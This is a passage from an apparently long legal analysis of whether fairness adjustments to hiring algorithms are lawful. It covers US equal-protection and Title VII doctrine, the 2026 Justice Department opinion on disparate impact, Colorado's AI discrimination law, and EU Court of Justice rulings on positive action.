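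The Supreme Court struck the programme down. It reasoned that the city should have counted qualified firms rather than residents, because most residents are not qualified to run a building project. The city had not identified discrimination by itself or by particular contractors, and a general claim about discrimination in the industry could not show how large a remedy was needed. However, the Court said a city could act if it had become a "passive participant" in local discrimination, for example by paying contractors who excluded minority firms.

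Universities had a second justification, the educational benefits of diversity. This justified the flexible programme in *Grutter* but not the automatic 20 points in *Gratz*, a fifth of the 100 points that guaranteed admission.

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (*SFFA*, 2023) ended even flexible racial preferences in university admissions. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that goals such as training future leaders were too vague for courts to measure, that the preferences had no logical end point, and that admissions are zero-sum. A university may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life. The majority listed only two interests that the Court had accepted as compelling outside higher education: remedying specific, identified discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute, and preventing imminent dangers in prisons, such as a race riot.

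Before *SFFA*, Bent argued that a government's fairness constraint might be upheld because it treats race as one factor among many, as the law school's admissions policy did in *Grutter*. That argument now has little chance of succeeding.

The constitutional test for sex is easier to pass than the test for race. A government must show that treating men and women differently is substantially related to an important goal. But many statistical arguments fail even this test. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), a state let women buy weak beer at a younger age than men. As Ho and Xiang recount, police had arrested 2% of the young men for driving under the influence and 0.18% of the young women. The Supreme Court did not think this difference justified the rule. Justice John Paul Stevens later pointed out the odd result that a government can help women more easily than it can help black people.

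### A weight in a model as Gratz points

Measure 3 is equivalent to a five-point bonus for group B. If *s* is an applicant's score and *b* is 1 for group B and 0 for group A, the applicant passes when

s + 5b ≥ 70

Michigan's rule had the same form, with 20 points instead of five. Measure 4 also amounts to a bonus, but its size depends on the applicants, because the employer in effect adds however many points equalise the pass rates. Measure 5 is a small bonus too. If all scores are whole numbers, adding half a point to everyone in group B breaks every tie in that group's favour and changes nothing else.

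Having a person review the scores would probably not help. Ho and Xiang observe that the reviewer can hide a preference only by adjusting for race in her head, which makes the decision harder to inspect without making it fairer.

A lawsuit in Houston shows how such points can decide a result. The Midtown Management District, a local public body, gave minority-owned businesses up to 10 points out of 100 when they bid for contracts. Legal Insurrection's *White-Owned Landscaping Companies Challenge Houston’s Racial Minority Preference in City Contracts* (2023) reports that, according to the complaint, Metropolitan Landscape scored 84.96 and lost to a minority-owned firm with 87.68, including 10 points from the preference. Without those points, the winner would have scored 77.68 and Metropolitan would have won the $350,000 contract.

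### Ho and Xiang's defence from government contracting

Ho and Xiang think that designers of algorithms should rely on the contracting cases, not the university ones. Their argument has four premises:

1. A government may use race to remedy discrimination for which it is responsible.
2. In contracting, it may do this with explicit numbers.
3. Statistical studies can provide the necessary strong basis in evidence.
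4. The preference is narrowly tailored if its size matches the discrimination the government has measured.

Contracting programmes have often used explicit numbers. Some set a goal, such as giving 5% of contracts to minority-owned firms, and others let those firms win with somewhat higher bids. Governments support these programmes with *disparity studies*, which compare minority-owned firms' share of contracts with their share of qualified firms. When a federal appeals court struck down a Defense Department price adjustment in 2008, it objected to the weak statistics supporting the adjustment, not to the use of different thresholds.

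Under this approach, the Court in *Gratz* would have considered how the University of Michigan had treated minority applicants. Ho and Xiang suggest that if the university's preference for the children of alumni had lowered minority applicants' scores relative to other applicants by an average of 20 points, the university might have had grounds for adding 20 points to make up the difference.

Suppose the example employer is a city and the groups differ by race. Group B scores seven points lower on average, and the city can prove that biased ratings by its own supervisors account for three of those points. The defence would support a cutoff of 67 for group B, but not 65. The other four points might come from unequal schooling, for which the city as an employer is not responsible. Tying the correction to the city's own proven bias is an advantage of the approach, because designers otherwise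 have little guidance on how large a correction should be.

It also leaves many gaps uncorrected, as Ho and Xiang acknowledge. A new agency has no past discrimination to remedy, and an agency that buys a model trained on another organisation's records may be unable to show that it caused the model's bias. Ho and Xiang hope that *Croson*'s remark about passive participants will cover some of these cases.

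### The contracting defence after SFFA

*SFFA* explicitly preserved the starting point of this defence, the interest in remedying past discrimination, but that discrimination must be specific and must have broken the law. Bove adds in *Massey* that a government using race to cure an imbalance must show "prior intentional discrimination". A model's unlawful disparate impact breaks a statute, so it might satisfy the wording of *SFFA*, but it would not satisfy *Massey* if nobody intended it.

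The premise that a statistical study is enough has weakened the most. On 28 July 2026, in *Landscape Consultants of Texas, Inc. v. City of Houston* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas permanently barred Houston and the Midtown district from using racial preferences in contracting. Houston had recently raised its minority subcontracting goal for services such as landscaping from 11% to 19%. White-owned firms had to subcontract that share to minority-owned firms, while minority-owned firms could count their own work toward the goal.

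Houston's new disparity study found that the city significantly underused minority-owned businesses. The city's expert said this showed that Houston was passively taking part in discrimination, but he conceded that the study had not identified any discriminatory act by the city. Midtown had no study of its own and admitted that it had no evidence of discrimination in its contracting.

The federal court that struck down Houston's race-based contracting programme held that *SFFA* applies to city contracting. The National Law Review reports that the court also held that remedying discrimination in an industry or in society generally is not enough to justify race-based contracting. JURIST's *US federal judge strikes down Houston’s race-based contracting program* (2026) describes the ruling as one of the first to extend *SFFA* beyond college admissions. The ruling had some precedent in a 2024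 decision, described in Jenner & Block's *Northern District of Texas Declares Key Provision in Minority Business Development Act*, against a federal programme that presumed members of certain racial groups to be disadvantaged.

The Houston decision rejects the kind of evidence Ho and Xiang mainly rely on, though it does not bind other courts and a higher court could disagree. Some of the programmes they had in mind are also ending without a final ruling. The federal Transportation Department dropped its own presumption of disadvantage in October 2025, and GSPC's *Underscoring the Pressing Need to Avoid Discrimination* explains that a court then closed the case against it without deciding the merits.

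An audit of a hiring model could produce better evidence than Houston had, because it may trace a gap to particular ratings by particular supervisors, whereas a disparity study covers thousands of decisions by many people. If the city could also prove that those supervisors had discriminated deliberately, the defence might still work. But it would justify only a small number of well-documented corrections, not a general method for making models fairer.

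### Applying the defences to measures 3, 4 and 5

These are rough estimates of each measure's chances under current precedent. A city must satisfy Title VII as well as the Constitution.

| Measure | Private employer, race or sex | City, race | City, sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Cutoff of 65 for group B | Possible with a valid plan | Only if the city's own discrimination explains all five points | Possible with good evidence |
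| 4. Top 35% of each group | Weak without an end date | Very unlikely | Doubtful |
| 5. Prefer group B in ties | Best chance, with a valid plan | Unlikely | Reasonable chance, with a valid plan |

A private employer using measure 3 can argue that all 160 people in group A who passed under the original model still pass. They face more competition, with 230 people passing instead of 210, but the Supreme Court allowed a greater burden in *Weber*. The employer would need to show an imbalance in its workforce and restore the common cutoff once it had corrected that imbalance.

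Measure 4 resembles the plan in *Weber*, since Kaiser also ranked people within their racial group and fixed each group's share in advance. But Kaiser's plan had a stopping point, whereas measure 4 would equalise the pass rates in every round, even after the workforce was balanced. It would therefore maintain a balance instead of achieving one. It also takes passes away from 20 people in group A. Adding an end date would bring it closer to *Weber*, but a cautious employer would not want to rely on the part of *Weber* that today's Supreme Court is least likely to accept. No plan can make measure 3 or 4 lawful if the model counts as an employment test under section 703(l).

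Measure 5 is closest to *Johnson*. Joyce got the job with a slightly lower score than Johnson's, so a preference between people with equal scores should be easier to defend. But a tie alone does not justify the preference. In *Taxman v. Board of Education of Piscataway* (1996), a New Jersey school board had to lay off one of two teachers with equal seniority, whom it considered equally qualified. It kept the black teacher for diversity. The Third Circuit ruled for the white teacher because the board was not remedying discrimination or an imbalance. An employer that prefers group B in ties therefore needs the same plan and evidence as one that lowers a cutoff.

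A racial tiebreaker is also hard for a city to defend under Ho and Xiang's approach, because its effect depends on how many applicants tie, which depends on how coarsely the city rounds its scores. The city could hardly claim to have matched the preference to the discrimination it had measured. Lowering the cutoff by a measured number of points would fit their approach better, although it looks more drastic.

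## Whether US disparate-impact law conflicts with equal protection

The *Ricci* defence lets an employer act on race only if it would otherwise face liability for disparate impact, so narrowing that liability also narrows the defence. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, concluded that the Constitution allows very little disparate-impact liability.

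### Scalia's unanswered question

Justice Scalia joined the majority in *Ricci* but wrote separately that the Court had only put off "the evil day" when it must decide whether disparate-impact law is constitutional. He argued that the federal government may not discriminate by race or pass laws that make others do so. In his view, disparate-impact liability often does this, because employers have to examine the racial results of their policies and make decisions because of those results.

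A defender of the law can answer that Title VII doesn't require quotas. Scalia replied that an employer that designs its hiring practices to reach the same result as a quota is still discriminating, "just one step up the chain". His reasoning would also apply to a developer who raises the training penalty λ until the pass rates match.

Scalia also suggested that courts could save the law by treating unequal results as evidence to "smoke out" employers that discriminate on purpose. He doubted that the statute fits this description, since good faith alone is not a defence under it. No other justice joined his opinion. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court later warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions, but it left the doctrine in place.

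### The Justice Department's argument

The federal government had turned against disparate impact before the opinion appeared. In April 2025 President Trump rejected the doctrine in Executive Order 14281, which the Justice Department quotes as objecting to a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups' results differ. In December 2025 the department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the law against discrimination in federally funded programmes. That was relatively easy, because Congress never wrote impact liability into Title VI. It did write it into Title VII, so the Office of Legal Counsel had to argue that the statute means less than the EEOC thought. Its argument has four premises:

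1. Impact liability pressures employers into racial decisions. Nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another, so nearly every employer has something to fear.
2. An employer that changes its practices to alter the racial balance discriminates on purpose, even if the new practice is neutral.
3. The government may not compel or encourage others to discriminate in ways the Constitution forbids to the government itself.
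4. Where a statute's wording allows, courts and agencies should read it so that it does not conflict with the Constitution. Title VII's impact provisions should therefore cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

The office's main example of the first premise, New Haven, is awkward because the city lost. It had no strong basis for expecting liability, so the law had not forced it to discard the test results. The office answers in a footnote that employers can have the incentive even when they would not be liable. That is a fair point, since employers must decide what to do before a court rules on whether they were at risk. But the office offers no figures on how many employers respond to a gap by favouring a group and how many fix the test instead.

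The second premise matters most for algorithms. The office says that neutral actions "motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance" discriminate against the group that ends up with a smaller share. On this view, measure 1 is intentional discrimination against group A if the employer dropped the useless feature in order to narrow the gap. The office cites Justice Alito's dissent in the Virginia school case, among other authorities. But the Fourth Circuit had ruled the other way in that case, as did the First Circuit in a case about Boston's schools. The office therefore presents a disputed position as settled law.

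The third premise is well established. In *Anderson v. Martin* (1964), the Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana law that printed each candidate's race on the ballot, because it encouraged voters to discriminate. But the Louisiana law served only to draw attention to race. Under disparate-impact law, an employer must justify a requirement or drop it, and can do either without preferring anyone because of race. The comparison with *Anderson* works only if employers have no realistic way to comply except by racial balancing, so the argument again depends on the first premise.

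### Three limits on liability

The office does not ask courts to strike down the impact provisions. It proposes three limits and says that all of them are necessary.

| Step | Title VII's wording | The 2026 opinion | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business necessity | The employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Practices are presumptively job-related, and a rational or helpful one is enough | The original model probably passes, because it predicts performance |
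| Causation | The claimant must show that a particular practice causes the gap | The same, with convincing detail from the start of the lawsuit | Easy to show, if the claimant can run the model |
| Alternative | One of two ways to win | Necessary in every case, and the alternative must be equally effective, including on cost | Measure 1 qualifies, but a less accurate model does not |

The first limit changes the most. The Office of Legal Counsel lists background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements among the practices it presumes to be job-related. Only a practice with no plausible connection to the job could create liability. A useless feature in a model might meet that description, as hair length would for most jobs. But gaps in employment have a plausible connection to most jobs, even if the employer's own data show that they predict nothing.

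The third limit is based on the inference that an employer that refuses a fairer practice with no disadvantages probably wanted the unequal result. If the fairer practice costs more or works less well, the employer has an innocent reason to refuse it. The office adds that the employer should also win if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. In a search for less discriminatory models, this sets ε, the acceptable loss of accuracy, at zero and lets the employer decide close cases. Under this rule, Upstart would have won its disagreement with its monitor over how much accuracy to give up.

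This is a sensible way to look for intent, though an employer may also refuse a better model out of inertia or because it has a contract for the old one. Applying it to disparate-impact claims in general would remove most of what distinguishes them from disparate-treatment claims.

The office also says that disparate-impact law protects majority groups on the same terms as minority groups. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Ames* concerned only disparate treatment, but the office thinks its reasoning also applies to disparate impact. On this view, if a new model reduced group A's pass rate well below group B's, people in group A could bring a disparate-impact claim. The office adds that an employer cannot defend a neutral practice by saying that it makes the workforce more diverse.

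### The attack on the EEOC's rules

The office applied these limits to two sets of EEOC rules and found both unlawful.

Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer whose selection process has an adverse impact should produce a validity study. By the office's count, the guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a study that correlates scores with job performance, 25 for one that measures an underlying trait, and 19 for one that samples the work. The office argues that the statute requires nothing like this, and that the expense pushes employers to balance their results by race instead.

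The complaint about paperwork is reasonable, particularly for small firms. But a validity study is also the best way for an employer to keep a test without considering anyone's race. An employer that can prove its model predicts good work has little reason to adjust the results. The office would relieve the pressure by presuming that models are valid, which would also protect employers whose models predict little.

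The second target was the EEOC's 1979 affirmative action guidelines, under which employers were to analyse their own practices, look for a reasonable basis for action, and then take reasonable steps, which could include goals and timetables. An employer could act without establishing that it had broken the law. The office objected that this standard is much weaker than the strong basis in evidence required by *Ricci*, and that the guidelines set no end date and relied on broad categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic". This criticism is stronger than the one about validity studies, because these guidelines openly encouraged decisions based on race and sex. The office hinted that *Weber* may no longer be good law. Three weeks later the EEOC voted to rescind the guidelines.

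### What Callais adds

The opinion relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais*, which the Supreme Court had decided six weeks earlier. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act forbids certain discriminatory results in elections, and courts had applied it broadly for decades. In *Callais* the Court held that Section 2 creates liability only when the circumstances support "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred". A challenger who proposes a different electoral map must also show that it would serve the state's legitimate aims just as well. The Office of Legal Counsel wants courts to "update" *Griggs* in the same way.

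The parallel is that Congress had amended both statutes to address results, and *Callais* shows that the current Court will still read such a statute narrowly. Justice Kagan, in dissent, compared the new burden on voters to having to prove discriminatory intent.

But a state that adds a majority-minority district has to sort voters by race when it draws the lines, whereas an employer that replaces a bad test gives everybody the new one. The Court distinguished section 2 from Title VII-style impact claims in *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), as Kim and Eisler note in a footnote. The office also quotes a June 2026 order in *Allen v. Milligan*, a voting case, about the tension between certain claims and "our colorblind Constitution", but the office added the reference to Title VII in square brackets.

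*Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a Volokh Conspiracy post that welcomes the opinion, predicts how the issue could reach the Supreme Court. The EEOC would sue a company that had made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate-impact claims. The company would argue that it had to comply with disparate-impact law, and the justices would have to decide whether that law is valid.

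### Replies from the statute and from Griggs

A group of former EEOC leaders published a rebuttal on 1 July 2026, summarised in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They note that since 1964 Title VII has forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which sounds like a rule about effects. The argument has merit but is not conclusive, because the same clause contains "because of", which the Justice Department reads as referring to motive.

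The 1991 amendment is a much bigger obstacle for the department. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the claimant then had to persuade the court that the justification failed. Congress reversed that rule in 1991 and required the employer to "demonstrate" that its practice is job-related and necessary. A presumption that practices are job-related takes much of that burden off the employer again.

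The opinion departs from the amendment in two other ways. Congress joined the two routes to liability with "or", so a claimant can win either because the employer fails to justify the practice or because it refuses a good alternative. The office makes the alternative a requirement in every case. Congress also told courts to apply the concept of an alternative practice as the law stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*, yet the office cites *Wards Cove* for its rule that an alternative must match the original on cost. The office can reply that *Wards Cove* was quoting a 1988 case, but only four justices had joined that part of the earlier opinion.

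Under the principle of constitutional avoidance, a court can choose the safer reading of a statute only if the words allow it. "Business necessity" is vague enough for a court to lower the standard somewhat, but it is harder to see how a court could read "or" as "and".

*Griggs* is just as hard to fit into the theory. The office now presumes that requirements like Duke Power's (a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test) are job-related. It explains *Griggs* as a case with a serious risk of deliberate discrimination, since the company had rigidly segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Although this history makes the lower courts' finding of innocent intent hard to believe, the Supreme Court accepted that finding and still ruled against the company, because "absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem" procedures that hold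 a group back without good reason.

The former officials also object that the office based its constitutional argument on Scalia's solo concurrence and passed over the *Ricci* majority's solution, the strong-basis standard. This objection is strong as a matter of precedent, but the majority left the constitutional question open, so the Court is free to answer it differently.

The office's critics have the stronger argument under existing law, but *Callais* makes it risky to assume the Supreme Court will agree with them.

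### Do algorithms make the doctrine easier to defend?

Kim and Eisler argue that disparate-impact law suits algorithms better than the human decision-makers it was written for, and may therefore be easier to defend constitutionally when software makes the decision.

They point out that a model is easy to rerun with one input changed, and also that an algorithm is *flat*, meaning it is one process with defined inputs and outputs, whereas a manager's decision mixes stated criteria with habit and office politics. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a huge sex discrimination case failed partly because thousands of managers had used their own discretion and the claimants could not show a common way in which they had used it. A scoring model used for every applicant avoids that problem.

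They add that courts have narrowed disparate-impact law partly to avoid second-guessing human judgement. With a model, there is "no human discretion to chill", and the system can be audited. If an employer's own engineers can't explain a model, the employer will struggle to prove that the model is job-related.

The argument about causation is convincing, so the second of the department's limits should be less of an obstacle to claimants who challenge software. The argument about explaining the model depends on who bears the burden of proof. If courts presume that selection tools are job-related, an employer whose model cannot be explained can rely on that presumption and say nothing.

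Even clear statistics about a model's disparities are weak evidence of intent, because a model has no motives and an employer that bought it from a vendor may not have known how it treated different groups. The statistics are stronger evidence if the employer learned that an equally accurate model with a smaller gap was available and turned it down. With software, a claimant can prove both facts with some precision, so Kim and Eisler's theory fits the department's third limit quite well. But the theory would reach only employers that had looked at the alternatives or received them from someone else.

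Most applicants can't get that far because they see only their own results. Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and received only rejections, one of them within an hour. Kim and Eisler propose three remedies: letting testers sue after submitting invented applications, giving regulators a right to audit results, and making employers report their algorithms' results by group.

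They model the third on the EEO-1 form, which larger employers use to report the race and sex of their workforce. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing that form and five similar ones.

### Whom the opinion binds

National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes the opinion as binding on all federal agencies. The opinion does not bind courts, and Kim and Eisler note that a later administration can overrule it.

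Private claimants can still bring disparate-impact cases under Title VII despite the DOJ opinion, as Zheliabovskii (2026) explains in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. State and local agencies can also enforce their own statutes, some of which go further. The opinion leaves out impact claims about age because the Constitution does not treat age like race.

The agencies have been putting the opinion into practice. On 16 October 2026, the White House received matching rules from the EEOC and the Justice Department rescinding the Uniform Guidelines. Both were still awaiting approval in late October, according to a government list, *Executive Order Review Search Results* (2026), and neither seems to have come into force by early December. The EEOC's rule would not by itself affect other agencies, as the National Law Review points out, but the Labor Department and the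 federal personnel office have already dropped the guidelines. None of the federal bodies that adopted the guidelines in 1978, or their successors, plans to keep them.

In October the EEOC also voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on job applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Criminal record checks are among the practices that the Office of Legal Counsel presumes to be job-related, and they are easy to automate.

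In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC before the change of policy and signed the July rebuttal, argues that this is the wrong time to retreat from disparate impact. In her view, it is one of the few existing tools for making an employer show that a screening system measures what the job requires. Without it, an employer could reject qualified people for reasons that neither it nor they can explain. She is right that disparate treatment law is a poor substitute, since it usually requires proof of a motive and there may not have been one.

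### Colorado's AI laws

A dispute in Colorado raises the same constitutional question about a law written specifically for algorithms. In May 2024 the state enacted SB 24-205, which required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended disparate impact. The law covered decisions such as hiring, lending and student admissions, but exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

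Some of the law's supporters had reservations from the start. A year after signing it, Governor Jared Polis and other officials asked the legislature to delay it until January 2027. They included Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce it. The legislature delayed it only until 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, which develops the Grok language model, sued Weiser. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, including that the law would make developers stop pursuing objective truth and promote the state's views on racial justice. Two weeks later the federal government asked to join the case on xAI's side, and the court agreed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

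One of the Justice Department's (2026) two equal protection arguments was that a duty to prevent unintended disparate impact pushes companies into discriminating. This is the first premise of the June opinion, applied to a state, and it has the same weakness. A company could take reasonable care by removing useless features, as in measure 1, without giving any group an advantage.

The department's other argument, against the diversity exemption, is stronger. Colorado proposed to punish discriminatory algorithms in general but to excuse those that discriminated for a purpose it approved of. The state could reply that the exemption does not require anyone to discriminate, and that Title VII would still forbid an employer to lower one group's cutoff. But a government that writes a one-sided exception into a discrimination law is hard to call neutral. A court that agreed with the department could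 strike down the exemption and keep the duty of care.

No court seems to have decided either argument by early December. In late April the parties jointly asked for a pause, and a magistrate judge ordered that the law not be enforced for the time being. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order protected companies from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Colorado later replaced the 2024 Act with SB 26-189. A legal challenge normally ends when the legislature replaces the challenged law, unless the new version harms the challenger in much the same way.

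### What is left of the Ricci defence

The June opinion weakens the *Ricci* defence in two ways. More decisions need the defence, because the opinion treats a neutral change made to alter racial balance as intentional discrimination. The defence is also harder to establish, because an employer can't have strong evidence of likely liability if hardly any liability is left.

Suppose the example employer has already scored its 600 applicants and wants to re-score them with measure 1. Under the established reading of Title VII, its evidence against the useless feature might support the defence. Under the department's reading, the original model is presumed to be job-related because the model as a whole predicts performance. The employer would then need strong evidence that the feature had no plausible connection to the job.

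The fact that a better model exists would not help the employer either. An employer is liable on that ground only if it refuses to adopt the alternative, and this employer wants to adopt it. Using the new model in the next round would avoid a refusal, so the employer has no reason to revoke passing results from this round.

An employer that retrains the model before scoring anyone has traditionally not needed the defence. On the department's view, the employer might need the defence if it retrained the model to change the racial balance. It would then have to argue that it was removing an error, but could no longer add that federal law gave it a strong reason to look for one. Measures 3 and 4 would be even harder to defend, because they openly depend on group membership and would rarely have met the *Ricci* standard anyway.

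If the department is right, keeping the results becomes safer, because people in group B would find it much harder to bring a claim like Michael Briscoe's. An employer that believed the opinion would have an incentive to leave its model unchanged and stop measuring the gap. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion has complicated employers' decisions about whether to continue such tests.

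Stopping would be risky, because a judge hearing a private claim will apply the statute and the Supreme Court's precedents. The Justice Department's opinion would not provide a good-faith defence, since Title VII protects reliance on written interpretations by the EEOC. Employers could have that defence if the EEOC adopted the narrow reading in its own guidance. Withdrawing the old guidelines is not enough, because it gives employers no new interpretation to rely on.

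For now, federal agencies may treat an employer's correction as discrimination, and private claimants may sue if the employer makes no correction. Proof that a feature predicts nothing helps the employer against both, because it gives the employer a reason for measure 1 other than fear of a disparate-impact claim.

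## Positive action in the case law of the EU Court of Justice

EU law has explicit provisions on positive action, the European counterpart of affirmative action. Measures range from advertising a job to women, among the mildest, to quotas, the strongest. The Court of Justice accepts the mild forms fairly easily. But when an employer prefers one candidate to another because of sex, the Court generally requires that the two be about equally qualified, and that the other candidate can still be chosen because of their individual circumstances.

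### What the treaty and the directives allow

| Provision | Ground | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU | Sex, in working life | Specific advantages that help the under-represented sex to pursue a vocation, or that prevent or compensate for career disadvantages |
| Article 23 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights | Sex | Specific advantages for the under-represented sex |
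| Article 3 of Directive 2006/54 | Sex, in working life | The same measures as Article 157(4) |
| Article 5 of Directive 2000/43 | Racial or ethnic origin | Specific measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages |
| Article 7 of Directive 2000/78 | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Specific measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages |

The treaty article and the three directives share the aim of "full equality in practice". They let member states keep or adopt positive action but don't oblige them to, as Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues point out in *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024). The main exception is disability, where employers must make reasonable accommodation. The Court rejected a broader duty early on in *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, holding that an employer did not have to design its pension scheme around the family responsibilities that kept women from qualifying.

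EU directives allow member states to create exceptions for positive action, but a private employer can't rely on that permission if its government hasn't used it. An employer that prefers a woman treats the rejected man less favourably because of sex, which national law forbids unless it also contains an exception.

According to Mahlmann, in *Positive action (article 5 Directive 2000/43, article 7 Directive 2000/78)*, section 5 of Germany's equal treatment act permits suitable and appropriate measures to prevent or compensate for existing disadvantages. It covers ethnic origin as well as sex. Weerts and colleagues report that some other countries require positive action from both public and private bodies, while others leave out the private sector. The same change to a hiring model could therefore be lawful in one member state and unlawful in another, even if the Court of Justice would have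 accepted it.

### Priority between equally qualified candidates

The six leading judgments all concern sex discrimination and applied a 1976 directive. It allowed "measures to promote equal opportunity for men and women", in particular by removing inequalities that affected women's opportunities.

The first case was *Eckhard Kalanke v Freie Hansestadt Bremen* (1995). Bremen's law gave women priority over equally qualified men wherever women made up less than half of the staff in a pay bracket. Eckhard Kalanke and Heike Glissmann were both candidates for section manager in the city's parks department. Management proposed Kalanke, but the staff committee objected, and a conciliation board decided that the two were equally qualified. Bremen's law then required the city to give Glissmann the job.

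The Court ruled against Bremen for two reasons. First, it read the directive's provision on equal opportunity strictly because the provision was an exception to an individual right, and "absolute and unconditional priority" for women went beyond it. Second, Bremen was aiming at equal representation at every level, which in the Court's view replaced equality of opportunity with the result it was supposed to produce.

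Two years later, in *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997), the European Court of Justice approved a very similar rule. Marschall, a teacher, had applied for a higher-grade post at a comprehensive school. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia preferred an equally qualified woman because there were fewer women than men in that grade. Under a *saving clause* in the state's law, a woman lost this priority if a particular man's circumstances tipped the decision in his favor.

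The Court explained that equal qualifications do not give a man and a woman equal chances. Employers may promote the man because they expect the woman to interrupt her career or be less flexible about her hours. A rule that prefers women can offset that prejudice. But it must guarantee each man an objective assessment that considers all the criteria specific to the candidates, and the preference must give way if one of those criteria favours him. The criteria must not themselves discriminate against women.

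Ramos Martín (2014), in *Positive Action in EU Gender Equality Law*, writes that *Marschall* "clarified and relaxed" *Kalanke*. "Relaxed" seems the better word, because the Court in *Marschall* did not repeat its objection to pursuing equal results, and its point about unequal chances would also have supported Bremen's law. The clearest difference between the two laws was that North Rhine-Westphalia's contained an explicit exception, although the German court that referred Kalanke's case had said that Bremen's law had to be read as allowing exceptions where appropriate.

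France and the United Kingdom argued in *Marschall* that a saving clause changes little, since it has no effect in the normal case where nothing special favours the man. They described the clause fairly, but the Court was satisfied as long as the man's circumstances were genuinely considered. It is harder to say which circumstances could tilt the balance in his favour. The German state named seniority and being the family's sole breadwinner as traditional criteria that put women at a disadvantage. If the Court's ban on discriminatory criteria excludes those, a man needs some other reason to be preferred.

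### Hesse's plan, and what counts as merit

The state of Hesse had worked out such reasons in advance. In the European Court of Justice's *Georg Badeck and Others* (2000), 46 members of the state parliament challenged its law on women in the public service. The Court found that EU law did not rule out any of the five parts they attacked:

- **Appointments.** Each department set binding two-year targets for sectors where women were under-represented. A woman won a tie if the target required it and no "reasons of greater legal weight" stood in the way.
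- **Temporary academic posts.** The share of women had to be at least their share of graduates, higher-degree holders or students in the subject, depending on the post.
- **Training places.** At least half went to women in occupations where they were under-represented, unless too few applied.
- **Interviews.** Departments had to interview all the qualified women, or at least as many women as men.
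- **Boards and committees.** At least half the members should be women, but this was only a recommendation.

The preference for women could give way to weightier reasons, which covered five groups: former public employees who had left to care for family, part-timers who had cut their hours for the same reason and now wanted full-time work, long-serving former soldiers, seriously disabled people and the long-term unemployed. The preference was not automatic, because a man in one of these groups could overcome it.

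The Court treated the other parts of Hesse's scheme more leniently the further they were from a job. Hesse reserved training places rather than posts, and men could still train in the private sector. An interview gave a qualified woman an extra opportunity but did not settle who would be appointed. The academic quota followed the supply of trained women and could affect a decision only between equally qualified candidates, so it was less strict than it looked.

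Hesse had also changed how departments judged candidates' merit, which they did before applying any tie-break. Departments had to count skills gained by caring for relatives if these were useful in the job, and could count seniority only where it affected suitability. Part-time work and family leave could not lower anyone's assessment. The Court observed that these criteria were neutral as to sex but generally favoured women, and aimed at substantive rather than formal equality. Nobody in the case disputed their legitimacy.

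This may be the most useful part of the judgment for hiring models. A developer who stops a model from lowering candidates' scores for career breaks is doing what Hesse's law required managers to do. The Court discussed these criteria as part of assessing qualifications, before it considered the priority for women.

### A preference for the less qualified candidate

Sweden's rules went further than Hesse's. Sweden funded 30 professorships to increase the number of women, and universities filling these posts had to choose a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better-qualified one. The only exception was when the difference in their qualifications was so great that the appointment would breach "the requirement of objectivity".

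*Abrahamsson and Anderson* (2000) concerned a chair in hydrospheric science at the University of Göteborg. Leif Anderson came first when the selection board voted on scientific merit alone, but when it also took account of the special rule, it ranked a woman first, Anderson second and Elisabet Fogelqvist third. The woman ranked first then withdrew. A majority of the board thought the difference between Anderson and Fogelqvist was considerable, but the rector appointed Fogelqvist anyway.

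The Court held that EU law ruled out the Swedish scheme. Nobody could say precisely how large a gap in qualifications was too large, so the choice among sufficiently qualified candidates ultimately depended on sex. The scheme also did not require an objective assessment of each candidate's personal situation. The predecessor of Article 157(4) was in force by then, but the Court found that it could not justify the scheme either, because the selection method was disproportionate "on any view". The Court reached the same conclusion even if the scheme was limited to a fixed number of posts.

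However, the Court approved a softer Swedish practice, which preferred the under-represented sex when candidates had "equivalent or substantially equivalent merits" and each was assessed individually. Candidates' merits therefore need not be exactly equal, but the Court did not explain how close they must be. This leaves the approved practice with a little of the vagueness the Court had just criticised.

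The Court also required the criteria for judging merit to be transparent and open to review. An employer that defends its idea of merit with an unexplained model score would have trouble meeting this requirement.

### Benefits other than jobs

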